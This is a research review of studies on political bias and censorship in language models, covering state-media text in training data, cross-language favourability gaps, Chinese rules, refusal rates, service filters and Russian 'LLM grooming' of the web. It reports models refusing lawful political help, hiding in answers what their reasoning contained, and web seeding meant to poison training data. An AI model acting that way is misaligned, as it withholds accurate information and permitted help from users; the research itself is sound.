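The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, weaker in Korean, and weaker again in languages such as Spanish and Vietnamese that share few tokens with simplified Chinese. English answers shifted a little too. The researchers therefore expected any commercial model trained on state-coordinated Chinese text to give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

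### The same question in Chinese and English

In November 2023, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 questions in English and Chinese, such as whether a named leader is a dictator or whether a parliament represents the people. They translated the answers so that each pair was in one language. Nine research assistants, who didn't know the original language of each answer, then chose the one more favourable to its subject. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, for questions about other countries.

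That second average combines questions about other countries on which most of the assistants preferred the Chinese answer with questions on which most preferred the English one. A larger test helps to explain this variation. It put 828 questions about six countries to four models in spring 2024, with GPT-4o or Claude 3 Opus as the judge. On China, the judge preferred the Chinese answer in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Within each company, the more capable model had the higher percentage. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

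The researchers had three assistants label a sample of the pairs in case the judge models were themselves biased. Correcting the estimates with those labels barely changed them.

Most people don't ask chatbots questions like "Is Xi Jinping a dictator?", so Waight and colleagues looked at real conversations in WildChat, which users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. They estimated that 1.7% of the Chinese conversations were about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 46 users wanted the model to write something, often for school or work, and 29 wanted information or an opinion.

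The researchers then tested models on 822 WildChat prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites, each in Chinese and in English translation. All the models gave more favourable answers in Chinese. This matters most for the essay writers, who may hand in the model's wording as their own.

### Thirty-seven countries

If press control explains the Chinese result, other countries with a controlled press should show a similar result. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries, including Vietnam, Türkiye, Poland and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of a national language. This criterion excludes English, Spanish and Arabic, and it means that each country's media probably supply most of the text about its politics in that language.

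In early 2025, the researchers asked the same four models 134 questions about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in the national language and in English. They compared the results with each country's press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders. The lower the score, the more often the judge found the answer in the national language more favourable to the country than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the Claude models' answers were about equally favourable in both languages, and the GPT models' answers tended to be less favourable in the national language.

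Press freedom scores reflect the safety of journalists and the finances of the press as well as state control, which is partly why India falls into the same category as Turkmenistan even though it has many private news outlets. The pattern still held when the researchers replaced the scores with separate measures of censorship and of the state's ability to deliver a single political doctrine through the media. It also mostly held when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language.

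The mechanism probably isn't limited to authoritarian governments or to propaganda. Any institution could have the same influence if it publishes a lot of uniformly worded text in a language that few other sources use. A small test by Waight and colleagues, using official vaccination schedules from dozens of countries, suggested that public health agencies also influence models' answers this way.

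### Could something else explain the pattern?

If Chinese people write more favourably about China than English speakers do, a model would give more favourable answers about China in Chinese even without state-controlled media. Waight and colleagues accept that this explains some of the gap, and their experiment supports it, since general web text also made Llama 2 more favourable. But they argue that scripted news had a larger effect and that national pride doesn't predict the pattern across countries. The models weren't more favourable to Denmark in Danish or to Finland in Finnish, though Danes and Finns presumably like their countries too.

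The results for Russia and North Korea also fit the researchers' account better than they fit national pride, since national pride would not lead a Chinese writer to praise Kim Jong Un. This is only weak evidence, though, because ordinary Chinese people may have other reasons to view Russia more warmly than Americans do.

A model might also be more positive about everything in some languages, perhaps because it has learned a more formal or polite style in them. The researchers checked this by asking about the United States and China in all 37 languages. The link with press freedom mostly disappeared, although answers in the languages of less free countries were somewhat more favourable to China.

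The model might instead be adapting its answers to the likely reader, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Companies train assistants to please their users, so an assistant might soften criticism of Vietnam's government for someone who writes in Vietnamese. If it treated all readers this way, Denmark's government would benefit too, but a model could have learned that Danish readers expect criticism of their politicians and Vietnamese readers don't. That would produce the same pattern across countries as a controlled press. The two effects would also be hard to separate, because the press is one of the places where a model could learn what Vietnamese readers expect.

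No single study settles the cause. The search of CulturaX found state wording in a public collection, but didn't establish that any company used it. The memorised phrases show that companies trained on such text, but not that it affected any opinion. The experiment with Llama 2 shows cause and effect, though in a small model under artificial conditions. The comparisons between languages cover real products, but they are correlations. Waight and colleagues argue that state control of the press best explains the results of all six studies together. This seems right, but it is unknown how much of the gap would remain if China's press were free, and these studies can't provide an estimate.

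### Do newer models show it?

The commercial models tested in the paper were at least two years old when it came out, and the researchers reran several of the tests on newer models for a companion website. The site's *Model Audit* page covers GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4 and 4.3, and DeepSeek V3.2 and V4 Pro. All nine answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English.

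The smallest gap needs careful reading. The judges preferred DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer only 59% of the time, which might look like a sign of balance. In fact its English answers were already so favourable to China that its Chinese ones had little room to go further. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models with one another in the same language, using the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking players from the results of their matches. Each entry i gets a strength s_i, and the chance that it beats entry j is

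P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of giving the more favourable answer about China were about 40 times those of the average model. This implies that it would give the more favourable answer in roughly 98% of comparisons with an average model.

The gap in the new test isn't directly comparable with the older figures. A panel of models now judges the responses, and the researchers drop any question that a model refused in either language, whereas the paper's figures included refusals. Dropping refusals affects some models a great deal, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions.

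Good Authority reports that the pattern across countries also held for GPT-5.5, whose answers in a country's own language favoured those in power more where the press was less free. In *Cross-National Audit*, GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of these questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6%, so the GPT-5.5 result is more complete. Better models had not removed the problem, at least up to those of early 2026. A company could hide the gap by having its model translate every question into English before answering, but Waight and colleagues point out that this would leave the influence of state media on the training data in place.

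### Seeding the web on purpose

The researchers have no evidence that governments were trying to influence models when they produced the text in these studies. China's scripts were meant for newspaper readers. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on an open model for European languages, describes the clearest suspected case of a deliberate attempt, which is Russian. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 websites, now usually called the Pravda network, that spreads pro-Russian material in many languages. The network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Investigators concluded that it was probably aimed mainly at the training data of language models rather than at human readers, a tactic now known as LLM grooming.

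Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten leading chatbots in 2025, and their result is the one most often used as proof that the tactic works. *TildeOpen LLM* reports that the chatbots repeated false narratives from the network in about a third of their responses. This shows that chatbots pass on the claims, but it is weak evidence that the network caused them to do so, because the same claims can circulate on other Russian sites and on social media. Publishing millions of articles also doesn't guarantee a place in training data, because developers usually remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and a network that repeats itself in dozens of languages contains many of both.

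The one-third figure also does not separate the effects of training from those of web search. If a chatbot looks up an obscure rumour and finds only the network's pages about it, it may repeat the rumour even if its training data included nothing from the network. The network's claims can reach a chatbot through search within hours, and a few pages are enough if reliable outlets have ignored the subject. This can be traced because the chatbot often lists its sources. Influence through training takes months and is much harder to detect. An experiment like the one with Llama 2, using the network's articles and a matched set of ordinary Russian news, could show whether training on the articles has any effect.

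Researchers have begun to study how state-controlled media reaches models through web search. *SWARM* (2026) is a multilingual, human-labelled dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search engine results. It cites a 2025 report by Lesplingart and Châtelet of the Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found references to the Pravda network on Wikipedia as well as in chatbot answers. Wikipedia is a likely route into training data because developers value it highly. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer* sorts the websites that AI models cite in Persian by who runs and funds them, from the Iranian state to foreign governments and opposition groups. The audit couldn't classify 7.3% of the citations, most of which led to anonymous, recently registered Persian sites. These could belong to the state, the opposition or businesses seeking advertising revenue.

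AI has also made it cheaper to seed the web with propaganda. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines an influence campaign of 84 websites whose operators used a language model to write articles. On 50 of the sites, at least one article still contained parts of the instructions to the model, including a checklist that marked the step of extracting the original article as done. Operators who don't check their pages for such leftovers probably don't care much whether people enjoy reading them, but carelessness alone doesn't prove that they were writing for machines.

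The developers of TildeOpen responded by excluding web domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data and by filtering their Russian text by topic. To their knowledge, they were the first to filter state propaganda out of a language model's training data in this way. Blocking domains should work well against a network whose addresses are known, but it would do much less about the Chinese material that Waight and colleagues found, because nearly nine in ten of their matching pages came from sites that weren't on any list of government or news outlets.

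## What do models refuse or leave out because of where they were built?

Training text from a state-controlled press can bias a model without anyone at the company intending it. Chinese companies also restrict their models' answers on purpose, because Chinese law requires it.

### The rules in China and the United States

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require AI services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. The ban also covers terrorism, obscenity and false information. A provider that finds illegal content must stop producing it, correct the model (for instance, by training it further) and report the matter to the authorities. Companies therefore have a legal reason to change the model itself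 as well as filter its output.

Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment and must file details of their algorithms with the government. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. The internet regulator also follows up after registration. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes a campaign between April and July 2025 during which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive text.

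A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets more detailed requirements. According to a summary by Tech Jacks Solutions, a trade website, a provider must keep two banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions its model should refuse and one of legitimate questions. In samples of 300, the model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and at most 5% of the legitimate ones. If companies follow this closely, they have a reason to make their models answer questions about China blandly instead of refusing everything. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* warns that practice may differ from the text.

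The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt research and any product that the mainland public can't use. Pan and Xu therefore overstate the rule when they write that every Chinese model needs approval before release. In principle, a Chinese company could offer a less restricted model abroad.

The United States also has a rule about politics in AI, but only for models the government buys. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must write these principles into their contracts and can end a contract if the seller refuses to fix a violation.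 They may also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules. The memo exempts national security systems, doesn't require agencies to apply it to free open-source models, and lapses after two years unless the office extends it.

An American company can therefore make its public chatbot as partisan as it likes and lose only government customers. A Chinese company that offers the mainland public a chatbot critical of the Communist Party risks an order to suspend the service. The American rule could still affect ordinary users if a company sells them the same model it sells to government agencies.

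### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, four Chinese and five American. The questions covered events that the government had censored on social media, subjects from Human Rights Watch reports on China, and topics whose Chinese Wikipedia pages the government had individually blocked. Pan and Xu asked each model every question 100 times in simplified Chinese, and did the same in English for all but Baidu's Ernie Bot. They wrote the questions in June 2023. Seven of the models date from that year, and the other two, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, are from 2025.

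BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. The Chinese models' answers were also shorter on average, even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The results for accuracy are less clear. Pan and Xu called an answer completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts, such as that Gao Yu is a journalist whom the authorities arrested. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. But BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were in the same range as the American models.

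Some of the inaccurate answers look like censorship. One Chinese model, asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, replied that no official information in China described him as one. Another, asked about internet censorship, left out the blocking system known as the Great Firewall and praised the government for creating "a clean space". A third called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist who had worked on nuclear weapons. Pan and Xu count this error as a sign of censorship too, because it makes the truth harder to find. However, a weak model can invent a biography without any political training, so the error is poor evidence of censorship on its own.

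Weaker technology, general caution or customers with different tastes might explain why Chinese models refuse more. To check this, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that people in China can discuss at least from the official point of view. They confirmed that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each of them. If those factors explained the gap in refusals, it should have been about as large for these questions, but it was much smaller.

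The check is less useful against another explanation, which is that censorship had already shaped the training text. Chinese web text lacks the subjects that censors remove most thoroughly, so a model could have little to say about them even if its developer had done nothing. Comparing the Chinese and English results helps to test this. All the models tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, as one would expect if the training text mattered, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models.

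ChatGLM refused least of the four Chinese models and was the only one released before the Interim Measures took effect. That fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but it is only one model, and the university that developed it may have had its own attitude to politics.

Refusals can also affect users who aren't asking about politics. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

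### Changing only the country

In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared each model's answers with its own answers to almost identical requests, to avoid mistaking differences between companies for differences between countries. They wrote English requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity on 18 topics, then changed only the city names and the word for the government to set the activity in China, a foreign democracy or invented towns.

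The Chinese models were Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6. The American ones were GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Liu and colleagues also tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion), and reported them together. These are the shares of requests that each group refused:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in invented towns |
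|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

General caution can't explain the Chinese models' gap of 62 percentage points, because a cautious model would refuse the same request wherever it was set. The invented towns also show that naming a place isn't enough to cause a refusal. Kimi offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

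The American models also had a China gap, of about 23 points, which the experiment doesn't explain. The models may treat organising in China as dangerous for the user, or have learned the caution from Chinese text. Either way, a refusal about China isn't enough to identify a model as Chinese.

Liu and colleagues also tested an idea from research on Chinese social media. King, Pan and Roberts found in 2013 that censors left a good deal of harsh criticism online but removed posts that could help people act together. If AI companies had copied this policy, their models would refuse to help organise people more often than they refused to help criticise the government. The researchers therefore varied whether a request was for expressing an opinion or for organising others, and whether it supported or opposed the government. The Chinese models refused these shares, averaged over the three settings:

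| | Expressing an opinion | Organising others |
|---|---|---|
| For the government | 23.6% | 53.7% |
| Against the government | 41.7% | 65.7% |

Asking for help with organising raised the refusal rate by about 27 points, and opposing the government raised it by about 15. The models were more reluctant to help people mobilise in support of the government than to help them criticise it. Organising something non-political raised refusals by only 8 points, so the models weren't simply avoiding events and sign-up sheets.

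Even so, a refusal rate of nearly 42% for plain criticism is high if the aim was to stop only collective action. The models could tell criticism from organising. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four recognised political criticism as not mobilising anyone in 95% of cases, though Doubao refused to classify some of the requests. A company that faces larger penalties for allowing too much than for blocking too much has good reason to forbid more than the state's own censors would. Liu and colleagues consider this a possible explanation, along with training data and the side effects of ordinary safety training, but their experiment can't distinguish between the three.

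They also give a warning about comparing countries. In a separate test, they used 58 political requests that would help an authoritarian ruler, on subjects such as rigging elections and suppressing opponents, and 58 non-political harmful requests of similar severity. They wanted to know whether Chinese models were *especially* strict about politics:

D = (C_political − C_other) − (A_political − A_other)

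The refusal rates of the Chinese and American models differed by 18.4 points, which suggests that where a model was built affects what it refuses. But the difference fell to 16.8 points without GPT-4o, and to −0.9 without GPT-4o and Gemini. With only eight models, the 18.4-point difference could also easily be due to chance.

This is consistent with the much larger gap that Pan and Xu found, because they asked for information about subjects that are sensitive in China. American companies have no reason to train their models to withhold that information, but they do have reasons to train them to refuse to help rig an election. The measured gap between two countries therefore depends on the questions asked as well as on the models chosen to represent each country.

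### Filters around the model

None of these results shows whether a restriction is in the model's weights or in the service layer around it. Filters in the service layer are the easier part to observe. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, studied the web versions of five Chinese chatbots in March 2025. They sent 80 questions in three written forms of language, five times each, and recorded the data that passed between the browser and the service. This table gives the number of questions out of 80 that a filter blocked at least once:

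| Service | English | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 |

All five services could both block a question before processing it and cut off an answer after the model had begun writing. Baidu Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi also blocked some questions after searching the web but before answering. When asked who the leader of China is, Qwen wrote an ordinary reply naming Xi Jinping, which the service then replaced with a warning about inappropriate content.

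Services blocked questions very consistently, but whether they blocked an answer depended on what the model happened to write. In 349 cases, a service blocked at least one answer to a question, but it did so all five times in only 29 of them. One full reply therefore doesn't show that the subject is allowed.

The study counted only filters, so Doubao's low count doesn't make it the most open of the five. A model that has learned to avoid a subject produces less text for a filter to block. In Liu and colleagues' later experiment, Doubao was the only Chinese model that refused even to classify some political requests.

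Ablove and colleagues also ran tests from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions at the input stage in all three places. The Interim Measures apply only to services for the mainland public, so these companies were restricting users the rules don't cover. Running one version of a service for everyone may be cheaper and safer for them.

### Instructions and reasoning

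Reports that a provider has restricted a model with hidden instructions need careful reading. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* describes how researchers at the China Media Project (2026) got Alibaba's Qwen3 to lay out "its internal parameters" for questions about China. They had asked about China's international reputation in a way that assumed Qwen3 had guidelines to follow. The model listed several, including to keep the answer positive, focus on China's achievements and avoid anything critical.

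Qwen3 generated this list, so it isn't a leaked Alibaba document, and models often produce whatever a question assumes exists. But the same wording about the United States, Kenya and Belgium produced lists that called for neutrality, so the leading question can't be the whole explanation. Most likely, training gave the model a tendency to praise China, which it then expressed as a set of rules. Its actual answer was that the world increasingly views China positively, with no negatives mentioned, although Pew Research Center surveys show broadly unfavourable, if recently improving, views.

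Axios also reports a warning from Estonia's foreign intelligence agency that DeepSeek "conceals key information" and inserts Chinese propaganda when asked about security. This is the agency's judgement rather than a measured rate, and its view of China may have influenced it.

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer allow another kind of test, because an answer may leave out what the reasoning contained. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese censors had removed. Nearly all the prompts were in Chinese, and the researchers sent them through DeepSeek's programming interface in February and March 2025. They scored each answer by the words of the topic it contained:

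R = 100 × (topic words in the answer) / (topic words in the reasoning)

Only 12 topics produced an error or a blank reply. Another 72 cases, about 11%, scored zero, meaning that the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer used none of its words. Law, politics and history had the highest rates of zero scores. No answers about science, the environment or the 20 comparison topics unconnected with China scored zero.

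Qiu and colleagues then gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared V3's answer with R1's. Words such as "transparency", "objective" and "government" often appeared in V3's answer but not in R1's. V3 is a different model and may simply use different words, so this comparison is weaker evidence of omission than the zero scores, which don't depend on V3.

DeepSeek's refusal rate was about 2% in Qiu and colleagues' study and 36% in Pan and Xu's. Qiu and colleagues counted only errors and blanks as refusals, whereas Pan and Xu also counted polite messages declining to answer. Pan and Xu's questions were also more sensitive overall, and many were about dissidents and protests, while the archive Qiu and colleagues used included broad topics such as public health and education.

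### What a downloaded copy keeps

A downloaded model runs without its provider's service layer, so it keeps only some of these restrictions:

| Where the restriction is | Does a downloaded copy keep it? |
|---|---|
| The weights | Yes |
| Filters on questions, search results and answers | No |
| Instructions that the provider adds before the user's message | No |
| An omission between the reasoning and the answer | Only if training caused it |

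Ablove and colleagues note that the filters they found are absent from the open versions of the same models. These studies contain less evidence about censorship in the weights themselves. Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work by Naseh and others, who tested smaller downloadable models derived from R1 on similar topics and found much more censorship than in the full model. The two small open-weight models that Liu and colleagues tested also refused more often when the setting was China, but one was American, and the combined figure doesn't show how much of the gap came from Qwen, the Chinese one.

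Refusals and omissions in Chinese models may also affect products that other companies build on them. Sunflower, the Ugandan model based on Qwen 3, could have inherited such behavior from Alibaba's training, although its developer's own training may have weakened it.

### Russian models

Russian models, like Chinese ones, avoid domestic politics. For *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Only 3.3% of about 156,000 answers were refusals, but the Russian models YandexGPT and Sberbank's GigaChat had very high refusal rates in Russian. Both refused most often about people born in Russia.

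GigaChat and YandexGPT often refused with exactly the same text for different people, which suggests that a filter replaced the model's answer with a prepared message. When asked about Hunter Biden, son of the former American president, YandexGPT once replied that many websites had information on the topic and linked to Yandex's search page, so what the user learned would depend on the search results.

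DeepSeek and Qwen likewise refused more often to discuss people born in China. With its default safety filters on, Google's Gemini refused most often to discuss people from the United States and other developed countries, so the tendency isn't limited to models from authoritarian countries. Not all models from those countries share it either, since Baidu's seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures.

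Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions. If at least 80% of the models mentioned a point about a person, such as a crime they had committed or fought, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as "soft censorship". Baidu's model had a high rate by this measure, but so did Claude, and both tended to write short answers. The models reached 80% agreement on any point for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so the results for this group rest on very few people. The refusals are better evidence, though some were only statements that the model didn't recognise a name. All the models were from 2024 or earlier, and the Russian ones may have changed since.

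### Does the language change the censorship?

Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused somewhat more often in Chinese, and the filters that Ablove and colleagues recorded blocked slightly more questions in Chinese than in English on all five services. These differences support a weak version of the common assumption that a Chinese model censors Chinese speakers and leaves everyone else mostly alone.

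The totals do not show which questions the services blocked. At the input stage, Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty when asked in English but usually answered them in full in Chinese. Noels and colleagues found that DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often in Arabic, which fits neither a policy aimed at Chinese speakers nor one aimed at the West.

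*Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* (China Media Project, 2025) asked Qwen in Chinese, Danish and English whether negative foreign opinion of China threatens national security. The English answer was the most restricted. According to Lingua Sinica's summary, it sounded like a foreign ministry statement, while the Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed how the state manages opinion. This one question shows that answers in English aren't always freer, but it can't establish a general rule.

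Liu and colleagues' experiment explains part of the disagreement. When they repeated it in Chinese, organising still raised refusals by about 29 points, almost the same as in English. But the gap in refusals between requests set in China and those set abroad was 42 points smaller than in English, partly because the Chinese models more often deflected instead of refusing. Deflections made up 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, compared with 2% in English. These answers sent the user to official channels or hedged so heavily that they were little help. Counting deflections as refusals widened the gap in Chinese, though it was still smaller than in English. A study that counts only refusals will therefore make these models look more helpful in Chinese than they are.

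Language can affect censorship in American models too. Noels and colleagues found that Claude and GPT-4o refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. They also cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when the prompt was in simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not when it was in traditional Chinese, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Censored training text is a more likely cause of that difference than a filter set up by an American company, because most text in simplified characters comes from the mainland.

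## Do models take their home country's side in politics?

When a model does answer a political question, it may show what Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, call absolute or relative bias. Absolute bias means rating its own country above other countries, and relative bias means rating its own country higher than foreign models do. For example, a model that gave its own country six out of ten when foreign models gave it three would show relative bias, but not absolute bias if it gave another country eight. Most of the evidence for home-country favouritism in models is evidence of relative bias.

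### Writing about 60 political issues

*Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026) measured the stance of texts that models wrote on request, because people often ask chatbots to write for them. Lim and Röttger collected 13,374 news articles and chose 60 issues from them, 30 from American articles that mentioned China and 30 from Chinese articles that mentioned the United States. They put each issue into 100 writing requests, such as a letter to the user's boss or the plot of a novel. Each request used three framings of the issue and two languages, for a total of 36,000 prompts for each of four models.

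Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then put each text into one of six classes: only positive about the issue, mostly positive, neutral or balanced, mostly negative, only negative, or a refusal. Lim and Röttger picked Gemini from six candidates because its labels best matched human labels on 500 of the texts. It scored 0.81 on macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

Subtracting the share of negative texts from the share of positive ones gives a rough balance for each model, in percentage points:

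| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama 3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

In English, all four models, including the two Chinese ones, wrote more negative than positive texts on the China issues. On those issues, GPT-4o mini was more favourable in Chinese than DeepSeek was in English. In both languages, the American models leaned positive on the US issues and the Chinese models leaned negative.

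The table is better for comparing models than for comparing countries. The China issues came from American news and included cyber-espionage and the treatment of Uyghurs, so DeepSeek's lower balance for China than for the United States in English doesn't mean that it prefers the United States. The US issues came from Chinese news, and some, such as panda diplomacy and closer ties between China and Russia, are hardly about the United States. A positive text about pandas raises a model's balance on "US issues" even if it doesn't praise the United States. This may be why the American models' balances rose in Chinese, although Lim and Röttger conclude that prompts in Chinese make models more critical of the United States.

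### Why language matters more on China and origin on the United States

To compare the effects of prompt language and model origin, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

P and Q are the shares of texts in each class under two conditions, M is the average of P and Q, and H is entropy. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical. For the language effect, the conditions were English and Chinese prompts to models of the same origin; for the origin effect, American and Chinese models answering in the same language. The language effect averaged 0.066 and the origin effect 0.056, a small but statistically reliable difference.

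Language had a larger effect than a model's home country on most China issues. Switching from English to Chinese raised the balance on those issues by 17 to 43 points in all four models, compared with shifts of 5 to 10 points on the US issues. Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's handling of COVID-19 were among the issues where language clearly mattered more.

Lim and Röttger suggest that differences between the English and Chinese training text are a plausible cause, which fits what Waight and colleagues found about state-controlled media.

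Origin had the larger effect on issues such as US influence in Latin America, US economic policy and the American response to natural disasters. This is possibly because English text already contains plenty of criticism of the American government, so changing the language makes less difference and any post-training differences stand out more. The study can't test this explanation. It also had only two models from each country, so some of the origin effect may be due to the particular companies rather than their countries.

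The contrast is in which effect is larger, since a model's origin also mattered for China. American and Chinese models differed among the most on the treatment of Uyghurs and China's control over Tibet.

### Ratings of leaders and countries

Asking for a rating is less natural than asking for a letter, but it tests absolute bias directly. In March 2025, Chang and colleagues had DeepSeek, GPT-4o, Grok and Mistral rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelensky favourably overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. Only DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping favourably.

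Even so, DeepSeek consistently rated Xi below Macron, and it put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among countries, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest and Russia and China lowest, though it rated Russia and China higher than the Western models did. DeepSeek was therefore strongly biased towards China relative to the Western models, but not in absolute terms. The French model, Mistral, showed neither kind of bias towards Macron, whom it rated no higher than the other models did. Grok rated Zelensky very highly, contrary to the stated views of its owner, Elon Musk.

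DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English. It also rated Xi higher than other models did, and this gap was especially clear in simplified Chinese. GPT-4o's ratings changed with the language in a similar way, although it rated Xi much lower. This similarity again points to the training text rather than company policy.

A year later, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a much more lopsided result using yes-or-no questions. It asked ten models in English whether leaders and institutions had done a good job, whether the user should support them and whether there were good reasons to protest against them. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the answer favourable to China all 60 times. DeepSeek-R1's answers were favourable 84% of the time for China but only 2% of the time for Turkey, so it wasn't simply approving of every government.

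No American model favoured the United States in this way. Grok 4 Fast gave favourable answers about the United States 3% of the time and about China 2% of the time. Its highest rate was for Taiwan, at 49%.

DeepSeek's two results do not necessarily contradict each other. They come from different versions of the model, and a yes-or-no question does not allow a lukewarm answer. A model that would rate Xi 3.5 out of 5 might well answer "yes" every time it is asked whether he has done a good job. DeepSeek-V3.2's 60 favourable answers out of 60 therefore show that it consistently leans towards China, but not how strongly.

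### Do chatbots prefer autocrats?

The Oversight Board's study is also the source of a claim that spread in July 2026, when Euronews published *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026). The claim rests mainly on how often the models refused to write protest flyers and satirical limericks. They refused 34% of these requests for five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities, compared with 14% for five places that don't. The second group included Chile, Japan and Taiwan, so "Western" is a loose label for it.

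The opinions the models gave don't suggest a preference for autocrats. Overall, the models were more likely to recommend supporting a government in the freer group. How often they said a leader had done a good job didn't differ reliably between the groups.

The models were, however, more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. The Oversight Board counted this answer as favourable to the government, but it often seems to have been advice about safety. The explanations mentioned risk in 57% of 232 such responses about restrictive governments, compared with 12% of 145 about freer ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick often advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, but whenever it gave an opinion on supporting their governments, it advised against that too.

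These averages depend heavily on Grok, Llama and the two DeepSeek models, which almost always gave an opinion. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely did.

### From favour to false claims

A slightly warm rating of a leader might not matter much unless it affects what a model accepts as true. Chang and colleagues tested whether it does by telling GPT-4o and DeepSeek how favourably to regard a leader, from 1 to 5, and then asking how much they agreed with misleading statements about that leader. Both models agreed more with flattering claims, such as that Putin rides bears, when told to regard the leader more favourably.

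The pattern was weaker for hostile claims. GPT-4o's agreement with them changed much less with the setting. DeepSeek usually agreed with them less as its assigned favour rose, but it disagreed at every setting with the claims that Xi was under house arrest and that Macron's wife is transgender. Chang and colleagues conclude that propaganda glorifying a leader passes through models more easily than propaganda attacking one, because developers train models to avoid abuse.

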